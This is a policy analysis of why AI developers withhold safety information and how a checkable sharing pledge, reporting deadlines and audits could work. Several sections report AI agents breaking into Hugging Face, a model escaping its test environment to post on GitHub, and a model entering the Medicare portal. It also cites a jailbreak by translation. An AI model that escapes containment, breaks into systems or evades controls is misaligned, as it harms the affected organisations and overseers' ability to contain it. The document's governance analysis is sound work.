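Comparisons over time should be easier, because the indicators for information sharing have not changed since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covered eight companies. But the 2026 edition uses evidence only up to 3 June, more than five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Its grades therefore do not reflect how quickly OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google told anyone about that summer's break-ins. The institute publishes the index twice a year, and the next edition will be the first that can include this evidence.

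## Legal and commercial reasons for withholding information

A company with a poor score on information sharing may have kept its exchanges private. Companies and their lawyers have five main reasons for withholding information: antitrust law, liability, trade secrets, customers' privacy and the danger of helping attackers. Each has some force, but a reason that justifies keeping a warning confidential often doesn't justify withholding it altogether.

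### What antitrust law forbids

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most exchanges of information case by case under the rule of reason, which asks whether the exchange harms competition more than it helps. For example, airlines that tell one another next summer's fares can each raise prices without fear of being undercut, but passengers lose nothing if the airlines tell one another about a faulty engine part.

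Company A's warning about the translation trick is like the one about the engine part. It would be riskier if Company A's engineer also said that the company was holding back its next model until September and asked when Company B planned to launch. The two companies could then time their releases so that neither lost customers to the other.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* roughly distinguishes sharing model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incident reports, which resembles the cybersecurity warnings that American enforcers already accept, from discussing model capabilities, release dates and training budgets, which comes closer to what antitrust law forbids. Warnings about capabilities of concern are therefore hard to classify, because they also reveal information about a future product to competitors.

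Under antitrust law, a safety motive doesn't justify an agreement that suppresses competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case to argue that safety benefits shouldn't offset lost competition.

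Even so, antitrust law is a weak excuse for withholding information about a jailbreak. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also have an agreement that their lawyers designed with antitrust law in mind. Antitrust law is also no reason to withhold a warning from a government, because a company that briefs CAISI isn't making an agreement with a competitor.

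### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress went further than the agencies in December 2015, when it passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* explains, the Act authorises companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government and each other. Indicators help to describe or identify an attack or a security flaw, and defensive measures protect against them. Companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging either for cybersecurity purposes.

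The Act's definitions concern the security of computer systems and the data on them. Congress wrote them seven years before the release of ChatGPT, and they cover some AI safety matters better than others. The table gives the most natural reading of the definitions, but a court might read them differently in doubtful cases.

| Information | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The address of a server that sends out malware | Yes | It identifies an attack on computer systems |
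| A flaw that a model found in a hospital's records software | Yes | The definition includes security vulnerabilities |
| How an AI agent broke into another company's systems | Probably | The method is an attack, even if nobody ordered it |
| The translation trick | Unclear | It leads to malware, but it defeats a limit on what a model will write, not a lock on a computer system |
| Accounts that copy a model through distillation | Unclear | The Act excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service |
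| A jailbreak that gets help with a pathogen | Probably not | The danger is to people, not computers |
| A test showing that an unreleased model gives such help | No | It describes what a product can do, not an attack |
| The date of a planned release | No | The Act doesn't protect exchanges about future competitive plans |

Sharing information that the Act doesn't cover isn't illegal. The rule of reason still applies, and a company could easily defend a warning about a pathogen under it. But without an exemption, the company can't be certain of protection, which matters to cautious lawyers.

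The Act is in force at the start of December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed for about six weeks. It lapsed again on 30 January 2026, and President Trump signed an extension four days later, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). A stopgap spending bill made the latest extension, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports. On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave 11 December as the expiry date.

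The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Cybersecurity Dive reported that during the first lapse, federal officials and industry executives worried that the government might be receiving less information, but they did not describe a measured decline. Industry groups have also told House leaders that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the Act's protections. If they are right, another lapse would weaken one of the few new channels the government has opened.

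### The exemption dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow their most advanced work, and asked for an antitrust waiver. Accounts of what he wanted differ. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow one for coordinating on safety measures. Most of the later argument depends on this difference, because companies limit output when they agree to delay their next models but not when they warn each other about jailbreaks.

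Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent. Lehane and Amodei may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Still, Lehane's remark will make it hard for OpenAI to blame antitrust law if it ever fails to send a warning.

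Antitrust officials were unenthusiastic about the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." On 17 September Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the government's cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern and said that none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

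Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told an investment summit in Toronto that Amodei's request should raise red flags. He accepted that the risks are real, but wanted the public and governments to find the solutions in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Cohere competes with the companies that would benefit, so he has an interest in the outcome. But as a smaller developer outside the group, Cohere is also the kind of company that a private arrangement between leaders could hurt.

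*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

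### A narrower exemption for information

The most developed proposal for a statutory exemption predates Amodei's essay and has a different purpose. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. That would fill most of the gaps in the 2015 Act. As Claims Journal describes it, the proposal covers sharing information but not agreeing on a pace of development.

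*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But a Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed by 50 votes to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and at the end of November lawmakers were still trying to add other measures to it. If the exemption doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to start again.

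Critics of an exemption make several objections:

- Companies don't need it. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Miller also thinks companies have more room than the debate suggests.
- It could entrench the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.
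- Industries have used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards before, as one of the Chamber's experts points out.
- Congress could write a rule that technology soon makes obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance.

In November, most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, didn't name the experts. It asked them about companies that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so their answers are poor evidence against an exemption for warnings.

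Guidance also has a weakness, which the lawsuit exposed. It tells companies how an agency intends to use its own powers, but Mondaq notes that private plaintiffs and states can still sue, and that courts may treat the guidance as persuasive but need not follow it. Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. The agencies issued their reassuring statement on cybersecurity in April 2014, but Congress still passed an exemption 20 months later.

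The objections to an antitrust exemption for joint slowdowns are strong, but they are much weaker for an exemption that covers only warnings. The narrower exemption would have a modest benefit because most such warnings are probably lawful already, but developers could no longer use antitrust law as an excuse for withholding them. If only the largest developers received the warnings, the exemption could still entrench them.

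### Liability

Suppose the hospital sues Company A over the June attack. The hospital's lawyers will want to know when Company A learned of the translation trick, and an e-mail warning Company B in March would show that Company A knew by then. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Company A not to send it.

But Company A's testers wrote their own report in March, and a court could order the company to hand that over too, so sending the e-mail only adds to the evidence of what Company A knew. The e-mail may help the defence, because a company that alerted others and repaired its filter looks more careful than one that filed the report and waited. A company that warned its competitors but left its own customers exposed has the most to fear from such an e-mail.

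Companies have more reason to fear regulators. If a company briefs an agency informally, the agency may later use the briefing against it. The 2015 Act contains a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects companies that share specified cyber information in good faith. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* lists safeguards concerning public disclosure, legal privilege and regulatory use. With some exceptions, officials can't regulate a company's lawful activities using an indicator it submitted under the Act.

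This safe harbour protects only the act of sharing, so the hospital could still sue Company A for running a careless filter. A similar rule for biological risks or loss of control would address most of the legitimate fear about sharing without letting a company escape responsibility simply by sending a warning.

### Trade secrets and customers' privacy

A trade secret loses its legal protection if its owner reveals it carelessly, but a company can share one under a confidentiality agreement and keep the protection. Even under such an agreement, the competitor's engineers can't forget what they read, so Company A still has good reason to withhold the design of its filter, its training methods and perhaps the full test results of an unreleased model. That reason doesn't apply to the translation trick, which reveals almost nothing about any of these.

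A useful warning can also leave out most of the commercial detail. Company A can tell Company B, "Test your models for help with this class of pathogen before release," without disclosing how its own model scored. The score would help Company B judge how urgent the test is, but Company B can run the test without it.

Privacy matters more for threat information than for jailbreaks. Company A's testers found the jailbreak themselves, so a description of it contains no customer data. In June, however, the company's records might include the attacker's name and payment details, the accounts of people whose passwords he had stolen, and perhaps patient records that he pasted into the chatbot. Competitors need some of the details that identify the attacker but have no use for the patient records. The 2015 Act requires companies to remove personal information that they know isn't directly related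 to the threat. Removing it takes staff time and may delay an emergency warning by some hours, but that doesn't explain a silence of three months.

Sharing information about attacks on business customers is harder because their contracts often promise confidentiality, and a hospital, for example, may not want competitors, patients or journalists to know it was attacked. Company A can usually still describe the method without identifying the victim.

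### Descriptions that help attackers

The best reason for secrecy is that disclosure could help attackers. Software companies have a well-established way to handle this risk. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company repairs it, and the details come out later. AI developers can't always release the details. A filter that blocks the translation trick in English may miss it in Welsh, and a developer can't recall a model whose weights are already on other people's computers. Details of how to get such a model to help with a pathogen may stay dangerous for as long as the model exists.

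So companies have reason to limit who receives the full description, and to wait longer before publishing it than they would with an ordinary software flaw. But the same danger is a reason to tell other defenders quickly. The criminal in June already knew the trick, so by staying silent Company A kept it only from the people who could have blocked it.

If Company A doubts that another developer can keep the material secure, it can send a general description and a test for that developer's filter but leave out the most effective prompts.

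### Whether reporting duties discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum regards trust as essential to sharing. It warns against information-sharing forums that trigger reporting duties, because companies "will rationally limit what they share". For example, if a law required developers to report every jailbreak they had disclosed to a competitor, a company could avoid reporting a jailbreak by not telling its competitors about it.

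When the harm itself triggers the duty, however, a company gains nothing by staying out of the forum. If Company A has to notify an authority because the hospital lost its records, it has to do so whether or not it warned Company B.

Other industries combine voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting. American banks exchange warnings through their Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), and since 2022 they have also had to notify their regulators of serious computer incidents within 36 hours. In aviation, operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident, while pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. NASA removes the names before it circulates the lessons, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't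 cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, probably partly because it has no power to punish pilots.

These examples show that protected sharing can exist alongside mandatory notice. The duties may still discourage some sharing, but there is no way to count the warnings that banks would have sent without the 36-hour rule. Aviation also has a much more settled idea of an accident than AI developers have of an incident. The FMF itself calls sharing and reporting complementary, so the disagreement is about how broad the reporting duty should be.

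Even a narrow duty could discourage a company from asking others what they know. Company B might reply to a warning from Company A by saying that criminals are already using the trick against Company A's customers. Company A would then know about a possible incident, and its deadline period would start. Lawmakers can reduce the temptation not to ask by starting that period when a company should have known about an incident, even if it did not.

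The Frontier Model Forum says that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have finished investigating by then. European data protection law avoids this problem by requiring a first notice of a personal data breach within 72 hours, where feasible, and letting the company supply the rest in stages.

### Confidential contents and secret exchanges

Someone who asks whether a company kept its pledge rarely needs the jailbreak itself. They need to know that the company sent something, roughly what it concerned, when, and to whom. Most of the reasons for secrecy have little force against releasing that much:

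| Reason | Does it justify keeping the contents confidential? | Does it justify hiding that sharing took place? |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law | Seldom; companies mostly shouldn't exchange the sensitive items at all | No |
| Liability | Partly, especially for legal advice and early findings | Weakly; a court can usually obtain the records anyway |
| Trade secrets | Yes, for details of models and safeguards | Only while the timing would reveal an unreleased product |
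| Customers' privacy | Yes, for personal data and victims' names | Only if the bare fact would identify a victim |
| Danger of helping attackers | Yes, sometimes for years | Only during a live investigation or an urgent repair |

Company A could have published this sentence in September: "In March we told five other developers about a way around our safeguards against malware." An attacker would learn almost nothing from it, and any of the five developers could contradict it if it were false. If even one sentence would reveal too much, the company could just include the exchange in a yearly count of such exchanges.

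Antitrust law gives companies a reason to be more open about the existence of an exchange, because two ways of reducing their legal risk require them to let the public know they are cooperating. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department normally publishes both the request and its answer. Competitors that set up a joint research venture can limit the damages they might have to pay by notifying the government, which then publishes their names and the venture's purpose. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the statute behind this second option as only partial protection.

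The consumers' lawsuit, by contrast, discourages disclosure. The plaintiffs quoted chief executives' public remarks against them, so company lawyers will probably advise everyone to say less. But those remarks were about slowing development, and a dated statement that one company warned another about a jailbreak would be poor evidence of a plan to limit output.

Some confidentiality agreements forbid the parties to reveal even that they exchanged information. A company bound by one can truthfully say that it isn't free to talk. It may have had little choice about the terms if the other party is a government with classified findings, but competitors who wrote an agreement together can change it.

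## Writing a sharing pledge that can be checked

A company can keep the contents of a warning secret and still let outsiders check that it sent one, but only if its pledge sets out what it must send, to whom and by when. The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts mostly leave this open. Five gaps make them hard to check, and each has a fairly simple remedy:

| Gap in the pledge | What a company can answer when challenged | Remedy |
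|---|---|---|
| No defined trigger | Nothing important enough happened | List the events that the company must share |
| No deadline | We were still investigating | Set a number of hours or days, and define when the count starts |
| No named recipient | We told the appropriate partners | Name the offices and companies |
| No record of what the company ought to have shared | We shared everything that mattered | Log every event that meets the trigger, including those the company kept to itself |
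| No recipient confirmation | We sent it | Have each recipient return a dated receipt, and leave it free to publish the date |

Fixing one gap in a pledge does little if the others remain. For example, a 72-hour deadline never starts if the pledge doesn't define the event that triggers it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that when definitions of a reportable incident are vague, companies interpret them differently and their reports can't be compared. It was writing about legal duties, but the argument applies equally to its own members' pledges. Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House signatories, also called for commitments that outsiders can verify.

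### The missing denominator

The number of warnings a company shared doesn't show what proportion it shared unless we also know how many events met the trigger. Twenty warnings in a year would cover 80 per cent of 25 such events, but only 4 per cent of 500. The FMF has not published even the number of warnings shared through its own channel.

Only the company can supply the second number, so it can easily cheat by labelling 475 of the 500 events "routine", leaving them out of the log, and reporting 20 out of 25. An auditor can test for this by checking a random sample of the events that the company ruled out. If there are 5,000 of these and the auditor checks 60 without finding any that should have counted, there is about 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 250 (5 per cent) were wrongly excluded. Checking 300 with the same result lowers that limit to about 50. Sampling can expose a company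 that hides most of its events, but it can easily miss a few serious ones, so the auditor should read every event that looked severe at the time and sample the rest.

A high percentage isn't always better than a low one. If Company A shares 20 of 25 events and Company B shares 200 of 500, Company B shares a lower percentage but has sent ten times as many warnings. It may also have found more events because its staff look harder. A developer that barely monitors its models could find one event, share it and report 100 per cent. Readers need to know how many events the company found, how many it shared and how it looks for them.

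### What the reporting laws require

Existing laws already specify what the pledges do not, including what triggers a report, when it is due and who receives it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers critical safety incidents at frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's definitions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply.

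| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
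| How fast | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate rule |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

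The two state penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In both states, a report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, all of which Company A could fit on one page.

The European code sets deadlines by type of harm. A developer has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. Until the problem is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every 4 weeks. A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, must still report under the Act but isn't bound by these deadlines.

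New York's deadline is also stricter than California's because it can start at a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). A company therefore can't delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. A sharing pledge should borrow this rule, because companies otherwise choose their own date of discovery.

### Why the summer's break-ins fell outside the state laws

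California and New York recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

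A catastrophic risk means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on the hospital would almost certainly not qualify, because a criminal directed it and it would have had to cause harm on that scale. It would qualify more easily under the EU Act, which counts serious harm to one person's health.

These triggers work for disasters but are poor at catching early warnings. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks settling for such a narrow law was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was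 hurt either when another unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI disclosed that incident the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, KQED reported.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even if no one was killed or injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes this to mean that every escape from a test environment would require a federal report within 72 hours. OpenAI wants California to make developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. As a reporting trigger, that wording would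 cover both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, but OpenAI proposed it as a duty to monitor, which doesn't oblige a company to tell anyone.

As of early December 2026, nobody outside government knows how many reports companies have filed. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to issue its first yearly summary, with anonymous totals, until after 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028. The European AI Office isn't known to have published a count. The summer of 2026 was eventful, so a first total of zero from California would show only that no developer reported an event of the kinds listed above. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out its law will matter well beyond the state, and the form of this first summary is one of those choices. The summary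 would be much more useful if it gave delays and categories as well as a total.

### The Medicare notice and the legal deadlines

OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia 84 days after its model entered the Medicare portal. None of the three sets of rules clearly required that notice, because the breach injured nobody, New York's law had not taken effect, and the case concerned an unreleased model and an Australian portal. The table applies the rules' deadlines anyway, to show when notice would have been due under a pledge with the same deadlines. OpenAI said only that it discovered the breach in August, so the table uses the first and last days of that month.

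| Deadline | Due date if OpenAI found out on 1 August | Due date if it found out on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 4 August (notice 37 days late) | 3 September (7 days late) |
| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 6 August (35 days late) | 5 September (5 days late) |
| California, 15 days | 16 August (25 days late) | 15 September (5 days early) |

The notice of 10 September would have missed the two shorter deadlines no matter when OpenAI found the breach. It would have met California's only if OpenAI found the breach on or after 26 August. OpenAI has not disclosed the date, so outsiders can't tell whether it met California's deadline, which is a good reason to make companies publish the date of discovery.

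The deadlines also don't cover most of the 84 days, because they start only when the developer discovers the breach. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 31 August and sent notice on 3 September, it would have met all three deadlines, even though its model had got in 77 days earlier. A pledge with a deadline for notice therefore also needs some duty to look for breaches.

These rules would also have sent the first report to the wrong recipient, an office in Sacramento, New York or Brussels. None of them requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system its model entered, except perhaps where lives are in danger and that organisation is a suitable authority. OpenAI could have complied in full without telling the agency, which needed to know so that it could save its logs.

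### Whether the laws replace the White House pledges

The White House commitments last only until regulation covers the same issues, and the new laws cover only part of the sharing pledge.

They come closest on contact with governments. Both states require large developers to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. This is firmer than a promise to "engage closely with governments", and a company that files these summaries could fairly argue that the law now covers that part of its pledge, at least for catastrophic risks.

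The state laws don't cover the rest of commitment 2. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to join a forum, work on shared standards or warn a competitor about a jailbreak. Officials in both states may pass reports on to other parts of government, but the laws don't provide for sharing them with other developers. The European duty is also to report to the authorities, not to other developers. A signatory that has never trained a model above the thresholds has no reporting duty, so nothing has released it from its promise.

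### What counting showed in a government exchange

American officials have counted what passes through a sharing channel for years, and the results show that simple totals can mislead. The cybersecurity agency CISA runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, set up in 2016 under the cyber information-sharing law of 2015. Members send technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious address, and software passes them to the other members. The law requires inspectors general, the government's internal auditors, to review the sharing every two years.

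The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2022 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

The right-hand column alone gives a misleading picture of sharing. Its totals collapsed after 2020 and had nearly recovered by 2024, but by then the service had lost about two-thirds of its participants. Two participants accounted for most of the swing. A federal body that had supplied about nine million items stopped taking part in 2022. In March 2024 a commercial security platform joined and began to pass on data from its customers. The platform added more than four million items to each of two collections, making up 89 per cent of the public one and 83 per cent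 of the federal one. If the same items went into both, the total counts them twice. Without the platform, the 2024 figure would have been at most about 2.3 million.

The volume of information shared also doesn't show whether it was useful. An earlier review of 2019 and 2020, when participation and volume were both rising, found that the quality was "not always adequate" for members to identify and deal with threats, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied, all private. The private participants it interviewed found the service useful, but ten responses are weak evidence.

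One enthusiastic member could even more easily supply most of the information shared through the FMF's six-member channel. If the FMF publishes a total, it should also give the largest contributor's share. Its terms should require confirmation too, because even an official auditor with a legal mandate got replies from only 7 per cent of the people it asked.

The audit was possible because CISA kept records and somebody outside the programme had the right to read them. No public information shows that the FMF keeps such records or that anyone outside it has the right to read them.

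### What a company could publish

A yearly statement could contain enough to judge the pledge and nothing that would help an attacker. Company A's might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Vulnerabilities | Threats | Capabilities of concern | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events that met the trigger | 31 | 6 | 3 | 40 |
| Shared with at least one other developer | 28 | 5 | 1 | 34 |
| Confirmed by a recipient | 26 | 4 | 1 | 31 |
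| Median number of recipients | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Median days from discovery to first notice | 3 | 2 | 40 | 3 |
| Longest delay in days | 61 | 9 | 40 | 61 |

The third column shows that Company A told one competitor about one of its three dangerous capabilities, and took 40 days to do it. Readers could not have seen this from the overall figures alone, which look good at 85 per cent shared and a median of three days.

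The longest delay matters for a similar reason. If a company sends nine notices within two days and a tenth after 84 days, its median delay is still no more than two days, so another case like the Medicare one would appear only in the bottom row.

Small numbers can reveal more than a company intends. If Company A is about to release one model, competitors can learn something about that model from an entry of "3" under capabilities of concern. The company could write "fewer than five", or publish that column a year late.

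Readers would still have to trust the figures unless an outsider had checked them. An auditor could confirm in a paragraph that the log exists, that the counts match it, that a sample of the excluded events was properly excluded, and that the dates on recipients' receipts match the company's claims. The FRONTIER bill would require a yearly independent audit of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks, and would bar auditors that have a financial interest in the developer or in which the developer has one. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois has already passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors. An auditor already reviewing a developer's safety practices could check the sharing log at little extra cost.

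### A model clause

The following draft fills the five gaps. Its deadline and definition of discovery come from New York, and its first trigger comes from OpenAI's proposal.

1. The company will give notice when:
   - one of its models gets past another organisation's security controls
   - one of its models gets outside the limits of a test, or of its work within the company
   - anyone finds a way round its safeguards against help with weapons or cyberattacks that could also work on other developers' models
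   - one of its models reaches a danger threshold in the company's published safety framework
2. The company has discovered an event once any of its safety or security staff know enough to reasonably believe that it happened.
3. Within 72 hours of discovery, the company will send a first notice to every organisation affected, to CAISI and to the other members of the FMF. If a model got outside the limits of a test but stayed within the company's own systems, a monthly summary is enough.
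4. Within 30 days it will send a fuller account. It may leave out trade secrets, personal data and working attack prompts.
5. It may delay a notice that would help an attacker or obstruct the police. A named executive must approve the delay in writing, for no more than 14 days at a time.
6. It will log every event that it considered, what it decided and why, and keep the log for five years.
7. Each recipient will return a dated receipt, and may state publicly that it received a notice and when.
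8. Every year the company will publish its counts and delays by category, with an outside auditor's opinion on them.

When New York developers publish a safety document with redactions, they must keep the full version for five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the third trigger, Company A would have had to share the translation trick in March. Notice goes straight to the affected organisation, so it also wouldn't matter whether that organisation's government counts as a home government.

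### Testing the clause on the Hugging Face attack

The unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team noticed on 26 May meets the second trigger. Because the agent had left the company's systems, the monthly summary would not have been enough. A first notice would have been due on 29 May, 43 days before the attack began. It could have read: "One of our agents got onto the internet from a closed test. We don't yet know how. Please check your own closed tests."

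The draft would not have required prompt notice of the administrator-level break-in that responders found on 5 July. Because the affected service belonged to OpenAI, the company could have waited to report it in a summary at the end of July, well after the attack. The monthly exception needs a limit, such as "unless the model gained administrator-level control of any system". With that wording, the notice would have been due on 8 July.

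OpenAI's call to Hugging Face on 20 July would have easily met the deadline. OpenAI would also have had to notify the other FMF members by 23 July, although by then the attack was already in the news.

A warning in May might not have prevented anything, but the clause would have let outsiders find out whether OpenAI sent one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft would each have a receipt dated around 29 May if OpenAI had warned them, and any of them would be free to say whether it had one.

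### Objections

Companies can game counts. A company can turn one jailbreak into 40 by listing each language separately, or raise its total by sending competitors every trivial find. It would help to count methods instead of prompts and to ask recipients how many notices led them to change something. An auditor can also compare the log with what recipients received. These measures won't stop gaming altogether, but a company that inflates its count still has to share something, which is better than sharing nothing.

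Deadlines can also produce premature reports, as the FMF warns. The draft doesn't require an explanation in the first notice, and both state laws let a developer amend its report later, but there will still be false alarms. The log would record how many first notices the company later withdrew. If it withdrew a third of them, 72 hours would be too short.

*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that no networked test environment is perfectly sealed, so a rule that covers every escape could generate a steady stream of notices. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an office that can receive reports may not be able to act on them. The monthly summary is meant to keep minor escapes out of the urgent channel. If CAISI or the FMF's members still couldn't keep up, they could raise the threshold for an urgent notice, using the log to see which urgent notices they would lose.

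Keeping a log and paying an auditor also cost money. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts and leaders, who ranked information and incident sharing second among AI security priorities for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells audits to AI developers and could profit from more of them.

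No company has to sign the pledge, and that is the hardest objection to answer. But a large developer that wants its promise to count could make it enforceable under existing law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to comply. A company that put the clause into its framework would turn a voluntary pledge into a legal duty, at least for catastrophic risks, and would have to publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change to the framework. Company lawyers will advise against this because of the legal risk. Outsiders can still ask each signatory whether it will add the clause, and the answer would be public.
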